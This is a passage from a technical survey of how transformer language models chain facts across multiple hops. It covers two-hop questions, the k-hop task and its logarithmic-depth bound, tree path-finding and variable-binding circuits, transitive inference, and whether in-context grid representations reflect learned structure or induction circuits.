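Guo and colleagues tested models released in 2023 and 2024, and their paper dates from February 2025. Newer results show that the difficulty persists in some models of similar size. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained 64 models, 16 of them transformers, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens, mostly of filtered or rewritten web text. All the results were public by December 2025.

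The test has seven sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Random guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and all other models stayed within 5 percentage points of chance. Putting 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements removed most of the transformers' advantage.

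The difficulty lies in following the link between the two facts. When the prompt stated the birth year directly, transformers were right at least 99.5% of the time, even with 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording or replacing birth years with cities or colleges didn't help with two-hop questions.

Half of the models had extra layers that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. This mixing is close to the first step of the sequential query mechanism, but it didn't make two-hop answers reliable, possibly because the linked names in these sentences are several words apart and mixing neighbouring tokens doesn't connect them.

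Allen-Zhu blames the training data and recommends including multi-hop questions early in pretraining, because skills missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later. Llama 2's quick improvement after fine-tuning seems to contradict this, but Guo and colleagues report tests only on the kind of prompt used in fine-tuning, so the model may have learned a narrow skill.

The content of the distractors matters too. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that placing documents between the two relevant ones lowered accuracy on two-hop questions, especially when they were on a similar topic. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), both facts came from the same training document rather than the prompt. Adding unimportant details about the people involved had little effect, but adding facts about other chains reduced accuracy. Facts about other chains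 seem to do more harm than other extra text, although unrelated text was enough to harm the weak two-hop ability of Allen-Zhu's models.

Larger models can sometimes chain facts without writing down the intermediate step. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions this way. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to know both facts from training, so the scores don't measure how well it would follow links stated in a prompt. If a model is allowed to write down the intermediate answer first, a two-hop question becomes two separate lookups and no longer tests whether the model can chain facts internally.

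### Evidence from attention heads

Studies of individual heads in pretrained models also mainly use questions about stored facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) describes a typical example, in which the model has stored who someone's father is and who the father's teacher is, and must name the teacher. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports interventions on heads in 100 cases of multi-hop reasoning about such facts. Heads that mainly restored the bridge tended to be in earlier layers than heads that mainly restored the final answer, though many heads contributed to both.

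This order is consistent with retrieving the bridge first and then using it. But a model that learned both facts in training doesn't need to search the prompt for them, so these heads may do something quite different from the heads in the three-layer model.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes interventions on the heads that identify the bridge, using prompts that contained solved examples of a task with an intermediate step. These heads strongly influenced the answer when the prompt had 20 examples. Their influence was weak when it had only a few, even though their outputs already distinguished between different bridges to some extent. A model can therefore represent the bridge without making much use of it. When Llama 2 guesses between two families, it may have failed to find Beth, or found her and failed to search again with her name.

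## How do longer chains fit into a fixed number of layers?

A transformer can follow a chain with more hops than it has layers if it joins the links in pairs instead of following them one at a time. The sequential query mechanism uses one layer to record what came before each item and another layer for each hop, so $k$ hops take $k+1$ layers. When the model joins links in pairs, each extra layer doubles the number of hops it can cover. Small models have learned to do this on a task designed for it, but models trained on trees or variable assignments mostly follow one link per layer.

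### The k-hop task

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, extended the induction task to chains. In one hop, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. The k-hop task repeats this $k$ times and asks for the token at the last stop. If $X_i$ is the token at position $i$, the stops are

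$$\mathrm{find}^1(i)=\max\big(\{0\}\cup\{j\le i: X_{j-1}=X_i\}\big), \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i)=\mathrm{find}^1\big(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i)\big)$$

where 0 means that there is no earlier occurrence.

Their example is the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last token is "a", and the previous "a" is at position 6, followed by "b" at position 7, so the one-hop answer is "b". The second hop searches backward from position 7, so it skips the later "b" at position 9 and reaches the one at position 4. The next token is "c", which is the two-hop answer. A third hop fails because there is no earlier "c".

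*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the same task with up to three hops, on sequences where no symbol follows itself. Otherwise, a hop from the second of two identical neighbours would end where it began.

### Doubling the distance

Suppose one hop leads from position 40 to 31, and further hops lead to 22, 13 and 4. The first two layers form an ordinary induction circuit, but it runs at every position at once and stores the position it finds. After layer 2, position 40 holds the number 31, position 31 holds 22, position 22 holds 13, and position 13 holds 4.

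In layer 3, position 40 attends to position 31 and copies the number stored there, 22, which is the position two hops from 40. In the same layer, position 22 attends to position 13 and copies the number 4. In layer 4, position 40 attends to position 22 and copies the 4, which is the position four hops from 40. The same step in layer 5 would reach eight hops.

Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the k-hop task this way with $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers, one head per layer and vectors whose length doesn't grow with the text. The brackets $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ mean rounding down.

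| Hops | Layers at one hop per layer | Layers with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 16 | 17 | 6 |

The rounding matters only when $k$ is not a power of two. For three hops, the formula gives three layers, but joining pairs covers only two hops by layer 3, so this construction seems to need a fourth layer.

Guo and colleagues call the two-hop version of this idea the double induction head mechanism. If a prompt contains the pairs A B and B C, the position of C attends to the B in the first pair and copies the record of A stored there. A single search from the query A can then find C. Their three-layer model learned to search twice instead. Both methods take three layers for two hops, so the limited depth didn't favor doubling.

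The order of the facts determines what a later position can record about the chain. In Guo and colleagues' task, the chain runs forwards through the text, so a later position can record where the chain started. In the k-hop task, the chain runs backwards, so it can record where the chain leads.

### Could a model manage with even fewer layers?

Sanford and colleagues prove that the depth has to grow with the logarithm of $k$ if an unproven conjecture about parallel computing is true. The conjecture, called the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, is about many computers that each hold a small part of the input and exchange a limited amount of data in each round. It states that they need a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log n$ to tell a single ring of $n$ nodes from two separate rings of $n/2$ nodes.

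The proof turns the rings into a k-hop problem. It encodes each link of a ring as nine tokens, arranged so that two hops cross one link and $k$ hops cross $k/2$ links. The path therefore ends at the node where it started if there are two rings of $k/2$ nodes each, and on the opposite side if there is one ring of $k$ nodes. The computers can simulate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, so a transformer that solved the k-hop task with too few layers would let them tell one ring from two faster than the conjecture allows.

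The result also requires that the length of the transformer's vectors times the number of heads per layer grow no faster than $k^{1-\epsilon}$ for some constant $\epsilon>0$. Without this limit on width, a model could collect the whole input at one position and do the rest of the computation in an enormous MLP. The encoding takes about $4.5k^2$ tokens, so $k$ can also grow no faster than the square root of the text length.

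This lower bound describes only how fast the depth must grow, so it doesn't show that 16 hops need six layers. *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still describes the bound as conditional. It also shows that a form of attention that takes less compute, comparing a query only with keys close to it, can solve the task with a depth proportional to $\log k$.

Adding heads to a single layer doesn't help much. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer attention-only transformer with $k$ heads cannot solve the task for $k+1$ hops.

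### What models learn on the k-hop task

Sanford and colleagues trained models with two to six layers on sequences of 100 tokens with an alphabet of four symbols. Each prompt specified a number of hops between 0 and 16. Models with four layers did well on up to 4 hops, those with five layers on up to 8, and those with six layers on up to 16. A six-layer model that followed one link per layer could cover only five hops, so these models must have used a faster method.

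The five-layer model's limit of about 8 hops fits the pairwise construction better than the rounded-down formula, which would allow up to 15. Sanford and colleagues found attention patterns that closely matched intermediate stops such as $\mathrm{find}^j$. They concluded that the trained models resemble their construction.

*Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested models on chains of 32 hops in sequences of 256 tokens, which would take seven layers with doubling. A six-layer transformer reached 61% accuracy and a one-layer transformer 47%. Looped models, which gain depth without extra weights, did clearly better than shallow ones. But each model was trained only once. The one-layer result is also well above the 25% expected from guessing among four symbols, so the sequences probably contain statistical clues that help a model answer without following the chain.

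### Climbing a tree from the goal

Doubling suits the k-hop task because every position has exactly one next stop. In a tree, a node can have several children, so a model looking for a path from the root to a goal can't tell at the first fork which branch is right. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found in *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* that a small transformer avoids this problem by starting from the goal, since each node has only one parent.

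Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree, then the goal and the root, and the model writes out the path from root to goal. The model has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

Suppose the path is 1, 4, 7, 9, with 1 as the root and 9 as the goal. The model has to output 4 first, and it finds this node as follows:

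1. The first layer copies each parent onto its child's position. It also copies the goal, 9, to the final position.
2. In layer 2, the final position searches for 9 among the children and copies the parent stored there, 7.
3. Layers 3 and 4 do the same for 7 and 4, which brings the model to 1, the root.
4. The node just below the root on this route is 4, so the model outputs 4.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that do the climbing "deduction heads". Unlike an induction head, a deduction head searches for the token itself and copies the record stored there through value composition.

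Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input that should, according to the hypothesis, give the same result. If the head in layer 3 writes the node two links above the goal, for example, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share this node. They score the result as

$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

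where each $L$ is a loss and $L_{\text{random}}$ comes from giving every token the same score. For paths of up to five links, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. This is as far as six layers can climb, because the first layer only prepares the records.

### Several climbs and a fallback

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time, using positions that are no longer needed, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. If the final position holds the route B, C, G and a register token holds A, E, B, the two routes share B, so the model can join them and climb several links at once.

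A linear probe recovered these partial routes from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 93%. Brinkmann and colleagues also replaced the vectors at the register tokens with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four links and very little on paths of five, but it hurt predictions for longer ones. This supports the account, although predictions for long paths also depended on other parts of the model.

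One of these is a heuristic in the last two layers. For nearly every link in the tree, the model lowers the child's score and raises the parent's. It skips links from the current node, so the scores of that node's children aren't lowered, and those with children of their own get higher scores. Leaves elsewhere in the tree only have their scores lowered, while for most other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. The model therefore favours a child of the current node that isn't a leaf. This is often a good guess on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few other branches.

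The model joins partial routes in a way that resembles doubling, but only at the final position. In the k-hop construction, every position joins its links in every layer. The model may not do this everywhere because paths longer than five links needed help only occasionally, so it could reach high accuracy without a complete doubling mechanism.

Brinkmann and colleagues trained the model on links in random order but analysed only prompts that listed them from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary observations on other orders suggested similar mechanisms, with some differences, such as which register tokens the model used. The model also had one token for each node as a parent and another for the same node as a child, which a language model reading ordinary text doesn't have.

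### Following variable assignments

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) studies chains that run forwards through a program. A short version of one of its programs might be b = 8, q = b, z = q, followed by a query for the value of z. The full programs have 16 assignments and a query, with chains of one to four hops and other chains as distractors. A transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters learned to answer the query correctly in over 99.9% of new programs.

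To trace the answer, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 3, and patched single vectors from the run on the changed program into the original run.

In most programs with up to three hops, the number moved along the chain. It went from the "8" to the "b" in q = b and then to the "q" in z = q, mostly between layers 6 and 9. It reached the variable in the query by about layer 10, and heads in layer 11 moved it to the final position. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and the third hop, which suggests the model represents the number similarly at different points in the chain.

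The positions on the right-hand side of an assignment also held the name of the variable being assigned. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encoded the number and 26 that encoded the name. Swapping only the components along these directions between programs changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases for the number and 87% for the name. The name can therefore serve as a key and the number as a value, as in a lookback.

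Because of the causal mask, the model resolves q = b without access to the later query, which may or may not be about z. This differs from sequential querying, where the search begins at the query, but it still takes about one layer per hop. Doubling was mostly unnecessary because the chains had at most four hops and the model had 12 layers.

How the model handles the longest chains is less clear. In four-hop programs, patching along the chain stopped having an effect after the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. The number may be spread over several positions by then, so that patching one isn't enough, but the experiments don't settle this.

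### What became of the shortcuts

The model first learned to answer without following the chain. In about the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a number, and it was right 12% of the time. Accuracy then rose to 56% as it learned two shortcuts, answering with the number on the first line or the number on the second, if there was one. These worked because the programs favoured long chains, which usually start near the top. Between about steps 34,000 and 105,400, accuracy rose to over 99% as the model learned to follow assignments.

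The first-line shortcut persisted through training. When the answer was on line 1, the first layer moved the number directly to the final position, and patching it there still changed the answer more than 80% of the time at the end of training. The second-line shortcut had an effect only early in training.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism builds on the shortcuts and overrides them when they would be wrong, instead of replacing them. This is true of the first-line shortcut, but the general mechanism largely replaced the second one. Because the first-line shortcut remained, a correct answer doesn't show that this model followed the chain, even at the end of training.

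Models don't always learn shorter chains before longer ones. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), a model learned to follow one, two, three and then four hops when it had to apply position-based heads several times in a row. On a version of the task with letters, it learned all four lengths at nearly the same time because they all depended on the same late head in layer 11.

### Do pretrained models use more layers for longer chains?

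If pretrained models follow chains inside their layers, longer chains should take more layers, whether the model moves one link at a time or joins pairs. Curth and colleagues tested this on their family stories, which had two to ten links and no distractors, using five model families with up to 14 billion parameters. The task involves more than looking up names, because the model has to combine relations into a new one.

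One study used the logit lens to find the layer at which the correct relation first appeared at the final position. In the largest models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Llama-3.1-8B, the relation appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference and had low accuracy overall.

For their patching experiments, Curth and colleagues started with stories that mentioned only brothers and sisters. They changed one relation, such as "brother" to "father", which should change the answer from "brother" to "uncle", and then patched either the changed word or the final position. In longer stories, information generally left the changed word in earlier layers. It also began to reach the final position earlier, which they interpret as the model using more layers to combine information.

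This evidence is limited. The earlier arrival at the final position disappeared when the stories contained more varied relations. In the sibling stories, a model could get the answer by noticing the one parent in the text, without following the chain in order. Still, the results differ from earlier work, which found no link between difficulty and depth. Curth and colleagues attribute the difference partly to that work's less controlled tasks and its averaging over many tokens.

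In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a similarly modest effect on logic problems. A simple prompt states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the truth value of C. Some problems require the model to work out an intermediate value first. Chen and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. In each layer, they replaced the activations for one part of the prompt at a time with an average.

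The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expressions in middle layers and the query in late layers. In two-hop problems, the later computation was spread over more layers, but the order was the same. The order also stayed the same when the facts came after the expressions in the prompt. But two hops are too few for these experiments to distinguish doubling from following one link per layer.

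### What fine-tuning changes

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing ones, in this case only in the attention layers. The main results come from models trained on two to ten links:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| New stories with 2–10 links | Learned | Learned |
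| Stories with 11–15 links | No loss of accuracy | Lower accuracy |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |
| Layer at which the answer appears | Similar for all chain lengths | Later for longer chains |
| Layers that move information between words | About the same range as before | Many more |

Patching showed that both kinds of training led models to use more layers for longer chains, but the logit lens showed this only after full fine-tuning. With both kinds of training, information about earlier relations also moved into later relation words before the question, much as it did in the model trained on variable assignments.

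Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models fail on longer stories because they already use all their layers for the lengths they saw in training. This would fit a mechanism that follows one link per layer, but the models may instead have overfit the training stories, since full fine-tuning changes far more weights than LoRA. LoRA's success on longer stories is also hard to interpret. The family trees had only three generations, so longer chains contained more sibling links, which often leave the answer unchanged.

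### Writing out the steps

A model can avoid the depth limit by writing down intermediate results. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so the model can use all its layers on the next link. The chain can then be as long as the model's output limit allows.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that a transformer with a single layer can find paths in trees this way. To go from the goal to the root, one head is enough. If $X$ holds the parents, $Y$ the children and $x$ the parent in the most recent pair, the model's next output is

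$$\begin{pmatrix}X\\Y\end{pmatrix}\mathrm{softmax}(Y^\top Bx)$$

The learned matrix $B$ gives a high score $\alpha$ to pairs of identical nodes and 0 to pairs of different ones. In the tree with the path 1, 4, 7, 9, the model starts with 9 and finds the link between 7 and 9. It adds this link to its input, searches for 7, and finds the link between 4 and 7. In one more step, it finds the link between 1 and 4 and reaches the root, 1. A path of $m$ links takes $m$ steps.

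The match has to be sharp because the model feeds its output vector straight back into its input, so small errors carry over into the next pass. A language model instead picks one token at each step, which removes those errors.

Going from the root to the goal takes two heads and $2m$ steps. The model first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then uses that text to write the path in reverse. One head finds the next link, and the other writes a marker for the current direction, which it switches at the root. On the way back down, the model can find the correct child of each node in the path it has already written.

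Yang and colleagues also proved that gradient descent finds these solutions when all weights start at zero, and that the trained model works on trees that weren't in its training data, including trees of other shapes. Their proof assumes that the vectors for different nodes are perpendicular and that the training trees are perfectly balanced. Training also supplies the correct intermediate steps, so the theory doesn't explain how a model would learn them without that help. Each link enters the model as a single vector containing both parent and child. If they were separate tokens, the model would first have to join them, as the first layer does in Brinkmann and colleagues' model.

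Following a chain by writing out tokens takes more steps than following it by doubling takes layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least $k$ tokens to solve the k-hop task, unless the product of its vector length, number of heads and precision grows at least like $N/k^6$, where $N$ is the length of the input. For 16 hops, $k^6$ is about 17 million, so the bound matters only for extremely long inputs. They leave open how many tokens a deeper model would need.

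The order of the steps a model writes also matters. Brinkmann and colleagues' model also writes its path one node at a time, but it must start at the root. To choose the next node, it must already have traced the path all the way up from the goal within its six layers. If it could first write the path from the goal upwards, each step would require following only one link.

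## Does a model learn the structure behind the pairs it sees, or only replay them?

A model can do either, and its training largely determines which. Suppose a prompt says that A is above B and B is above C. A model that only replays pairs can repeat that A is above B, but the prompt has no pair of A and C for it to repeat. To infer that A is above C, the model must use the fact that "above" describes an order. Following the chain of facts to its last name, C, isn't enough, because the answer is a relation the prompt never states. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning transitive inference and have long tested people and animals on it.

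### Seven items in order

Geerts, Clopath and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers*, trained small transformers on this task. The models had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. The items were seven images of written characters in a hidden order, A to G. Each input token held a pair of items, and the next token labelled the pair +1 if the first item ranked higher and −1 if it ranked lower. In training, the models only had to answer questions about neighbours in the order, such as A and B. The test also included pairs further apart.

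Geerts and colleagues used two setups. In one, the same seven images kept the same order throughout training and the rest of the prompt was irrelevant, so the model had to store the order in its weights. In the other, every prompt had new images in a new order, and the model had to work out that order from 24 tokens listing all six neighbouring pairs, both ways round, with their labels.

The model that stored the order in its weights did better than chance at every distance between items. It was more accurate for items further apart, as people and many animals are. In its last layer, the pairs' positions along the direction with the most variation roughly reflected how far apart the two items were and which came first.

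The model that read the order from the prompt did well on neighbouring pairs. On more distant pairs, it did better than chance only when the pair included A or G, the two end items. Since A is the higher item in every pair it appears in, a model can place it above C without inference. A test with three items is therefore weak evidence of inference, because its only distant pair is A and C, which are both end items. A useful test needs at least five items, so that it can include B and D, which are neither neighbours nor end items.

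### Why match-and-copy stops at neighbours

The second model had formed an induction circuit. A first-layer head copies each pair in the prompt onto the label that follows it. If the question is about B and C, an induction head in the second layer matches it to the label that carries BC and copies that label, +1. The pair BD does not appear in the prompt, so the induction head has no label to copy.

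Partial matches don't help with BD either. Suppose the head also gave equal weight to every pair that shares one item with the question, in the same place:

| Question | Same first item | Same second item | Sum of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | BA −1, BC +1 | CD +1, ED −1 | 0 |
| A and C | AB +1 | BC +1, DC −1 | +1 |

The labels cancel out when both items come from the middle of the order, but they give the right answer when one of them is at an end. Geerts and colleagues don't report this calculation. They suggest that the model memorises which items are at the ends. Either method would produce the pattern they observed.

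Geerts and colleagues also ablated the second-layer heads. Removing any one of them had little effect, except for one head that had only a weak induction pattern. When they kept just this head and one other, accuracy depended on how strong the other head's induction pattern was. The induction heads can apparently replace one another, but the exceptional head's role is unclear. The researchers say only that it routes essential information.

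The architecture doesn't prevent transitive inference. When the training questions included distant pairs, the same kind of model learned to answer them from the prompt, although this took longer than learning the neighbouring pairs. Adding MLP layers without changing the questions didn't help. The original model evidently learned match-and-copy because its training required nothing more.

### Ranks from linear regression

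Training on a different task also produced transitive inference. Geerts and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 sequences of linear regression problems. Each sequence contained 12 examples of inputs $x$ and outputs $y = Wx$ plus noise, with a new $W$ every time, so the model had to infer $W$ from the examples. They then gave it the ordering task without further training. It answered correctly on distant pairs and did better as the distance grew. The model had no induction circuit.

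The likely reason is that a linear function can't memorise each pair separately. It can only add a number for the first item to a number for the second. Because the prompt lists every pair both ways round with opposite labels, the simplest fit gives each item a rank $r$ and subtracts one rank from the other:

$$r_A-r_B=1,\quad r_B-r_C=1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A-r_C=2$$

The result for A and C is positive, so A is above C. It is also larger than the result for neighbouring items, which would explain why the model does better on items that are further apart.

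This method assumes that the items have an order. In rock-paper-scissors, each item beats one of the others and loses to the other, so the three differences in rank around the cycle would each have to be +1, which is impossible because they always sum to zero. A model that fits ranks would therefore make mistakes on a relation like "beats", and the ordering prompts contain no information about which kind of relation it is dealing with.

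### Number lines and circles

A later version of the paper tests whether a similar effect appears in language models from the Gemini, Gemma and GPT-5 families. Each prompt compared 20 items in pairs and then asked about two of them. Some prompts ordered the items as in the real world (a whale is larger than a dolphin), while others reversed or shuffled that order. One version of the prompt told the model to imagine the items on a number line from smallest to largest, and another on a circle. The models could answer only "yes" or "no", so they could not write out their reasoning.

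Every model except the smallest, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, was more accurate with the number line than with the circle. The difference was greatest for reversed and shuffled orders, where knowledge from training doesn't help. Geerts and colleagues conclude that the models learned to represent linear orders in training and that the right prompt can activate this ability.

Part of the difference may come from the circle, which is a misleading picture of an order from smallest to largest. But the number line also gave better results than the plain question, and the improvement was again larger for the reversed and shuffled orders. These tests measured only answers, so they don't show whether the models assign ranks internally.

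### A map of a random walk

In the ordering task, a model that only replays pairs fails on distant items, so replay is easy to detect. In other tasks, replay gives correct answers, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the model has learned the structure behind the pairs.

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. The model had to continue with a neighbour of the last word, and they measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to all of that word's neighbours.

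Park and colleagues then averaged the model's vectors for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. Words arranged in a ring or a honeycomb gave similar results. When the words were the days of the week, arranged in a ring in scrambled order, the first two directions still showed the usual weekly cycle, and the next two showed the new ring.

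To measure how well the vectors matched the grid, they used the Dirichlet energy:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbours have similar vectors. The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as evidence that the model can predict valid steps because it reorganises its representations to match the grid.

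They also considered whether the model might just copy neighbours from earlier in the walk. As a baseline, they used the probability that the current word has already appeared among $l$ tokens when there are $n$ words, $1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$. For 25 words, this reaches 98% after 100 tokens. They rejected the explanation because Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which didn't fit the baseline curve.

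But the baseline assumes perfect copying once a word has appeared (or, in a second version, once it has appeared twice). A real induction head spreads its attention over many positions, so a single match in a long text may receive little attention. A slow rise in accuracy therefore doesn't rule out an induction circuit.

### The simpler explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) argues that such a circuit accounts for both the accuracy and the plot. Every step in the walk leads to a neighbour, so any word that followed "apple" earlier can validly follow it again. A model could therefore do well by replaying pairs, without using a map of the grid.

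The post tests this on Llama-3.1-8B by removing the heads with the strongest induction or previous-token patterns:

| Heads removed | Accuracy (approximate) | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

A model that gave all 16 words the same probability would score about 0.19. Removing just the top two previous-token heads reduced accuracy to below 0.60. Removing previous-token heads also stopped accuracy from improving with more context, but removing induction heads did not.

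The explanation for the plot is that previous-token heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Averaged over many visits, the vector for a word then contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j$$

where $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The post applied this formula once to 16 random vectors. Before the mixing, a plot of the vectors had no visible structure, and afterwards it showed a clear grid.

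The effect is easy to calculate for a ring of ten words. Each mixed vector is the word's original vector plus half of each neighbour's. If the original vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine similarity between two mixed vectors is 0.67 for neighbours, 0.17 for words two steps apart, and 0 for words further apart. Nearby words have similar vectors even though no component has computed the shape of the ring.

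Individual vectors also fit this account. When "math" follows "plane", its vector tends to lie between the two words' average vectors. The grid appears when researchers average vectors over many positions, so no single vector has to contain the whole grid.

The account is incomplete, as the post acknowledges. Previous-token heads are active from the beginning of the walk, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. More visits to average over can't fully explain this delay, because Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens. Real heads also transform what they copy, and do so across many layers, while the formula adds unchanged vectors once.

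### What would tell the explanations apart

Removing previous-token heads should reduce accuracy under either explanation, so this result doesn't distinguish between them. Removing induction heads is more informative, because accuracy fell to 0.40 even though the grid remained visible. A visible grid is evidently not enough for good predictions, though induction heads might still use it.

A more direct test is to change the map and leave the heads alone. If the map guides predictions rather than being only a byproduct, the answers should change. Park and colleagues moved the vector at the last word to another word's place in the plot. When they used three directions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the other word in 68% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. They describe this as evidence that the map has some causal role.

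jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a blog post, reports a similar test that removed the map's directions altogether. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. With 32 previous-token heads removed, accuracy was 28%, and removing the map's directions as well lowered it to 20%, close to chance. The post concludes that the map is a substantial part of how these heads contribute to the answer.

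These results are evidence that the directions in the plot play some part. But the same directions may also help to identify the words. Moving "apple" towards the place of "sand" could make its vector look more like "sand", and an induction head would then attend to what followed "sand". Removing three random directions is a weak control because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions probably carries little information about any of the words. A better control would remove directions that distinguish the words equally well but don't reflect the grid.

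### Using the map for something else

A model that has learned the grid should also be able to answer questions that require more than copying a pair. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. They call a representation inert if researchers can read it from a model's vectors but it has no effect on the model's response.

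They first changed only where the walk appeared. When it began the models' own response, the models reliably continued it with a valid word. When it was in the user's message and the models had to give the next word in their answer, they struggled. The vectors reflected the grid about equally well in both cases, so a worse map can't explain the difference. Reliance on an induction circuit might explain it, because in the second case several other tokens separate the last word of the walk from the answer. The model must carry that word forward before it can search for its earlier occurrences.

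The second test is closer to the question about B and D. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid", and the model had to apply it to another word. The walk never goes directly between words two steps apart, so the answer isn't among the pairs the model has seen. On the 4×4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time, and they performed poorly across the other settings.

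To test whether part of the difficulty was learning the rule, Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy usually rose a lot, to over 75% for some models on the 4×4 grid, so the models could often learn the rule when they had the map in words. The models' vectors matched the grid less well in the rule's examples than in the walk, which suggests that the models didn't carry the map over to the new task. Leading companies' reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, had only limited success.

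Together, these tests suggest that open-weight models mostly replay pairs in the random walk. The map could still help them predict the next step, and the interventions on its directions address whether it does.

### Patterns made of patterns

A walk on a grid has many valid next steps, but some sequences have a single right continuation that depends on more than the current token. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built such sequences by arranging the same few random tokens into different chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", and repeating the chunks in random order. The token after "c" can be "a" or "b", depending on the chunk.

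Harder sequences also grouped the chunks into larger blocks with a fixed internal order. In one block, "c b a" and then "a b c" are followed by "b c a", while in another, "b c a" and then "a b c" are followed by "c b a". At the end of "a b c", the last four tokens are the same in both blocks (a, a, b, c), so the model needs at least the last five tokens to predict the next one.

Saanum and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and all learned to predict both kinds of sequence. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend to successors from the right chunk or block. Others, mostly in earlier layers, kept attending to successors regardless of context. Removing all induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and severely damaged the largest model's, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

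The later induction heads rely on what Saanum and colleagues call context matching heads, which they found by training linear probes on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the one before it. The probes were over 90% accurate for several heads. Probes for the larger blocks were less accurate and worked best on heads in later layers, as one would expect if the model recognises chunks first and then uses them to recognise blocks.

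One context matching head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, in layer 13, looks like an ordinary previous-token head. When Saanum and colleagues removed it, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed the current one, so some other head must have supplied the immediate predecessor. But the induction head almost completely lost its preference for the correct chunk. Saanum and colleagues suggest that the removed head passes on information about more distant tokens. If an earlier head has already copied "a" onto the position of "b" in "a b c", a later head that looks one token back from "c" can copy both "b" and "a". Another head, in layer 14, attends to several preceding tokens directly.

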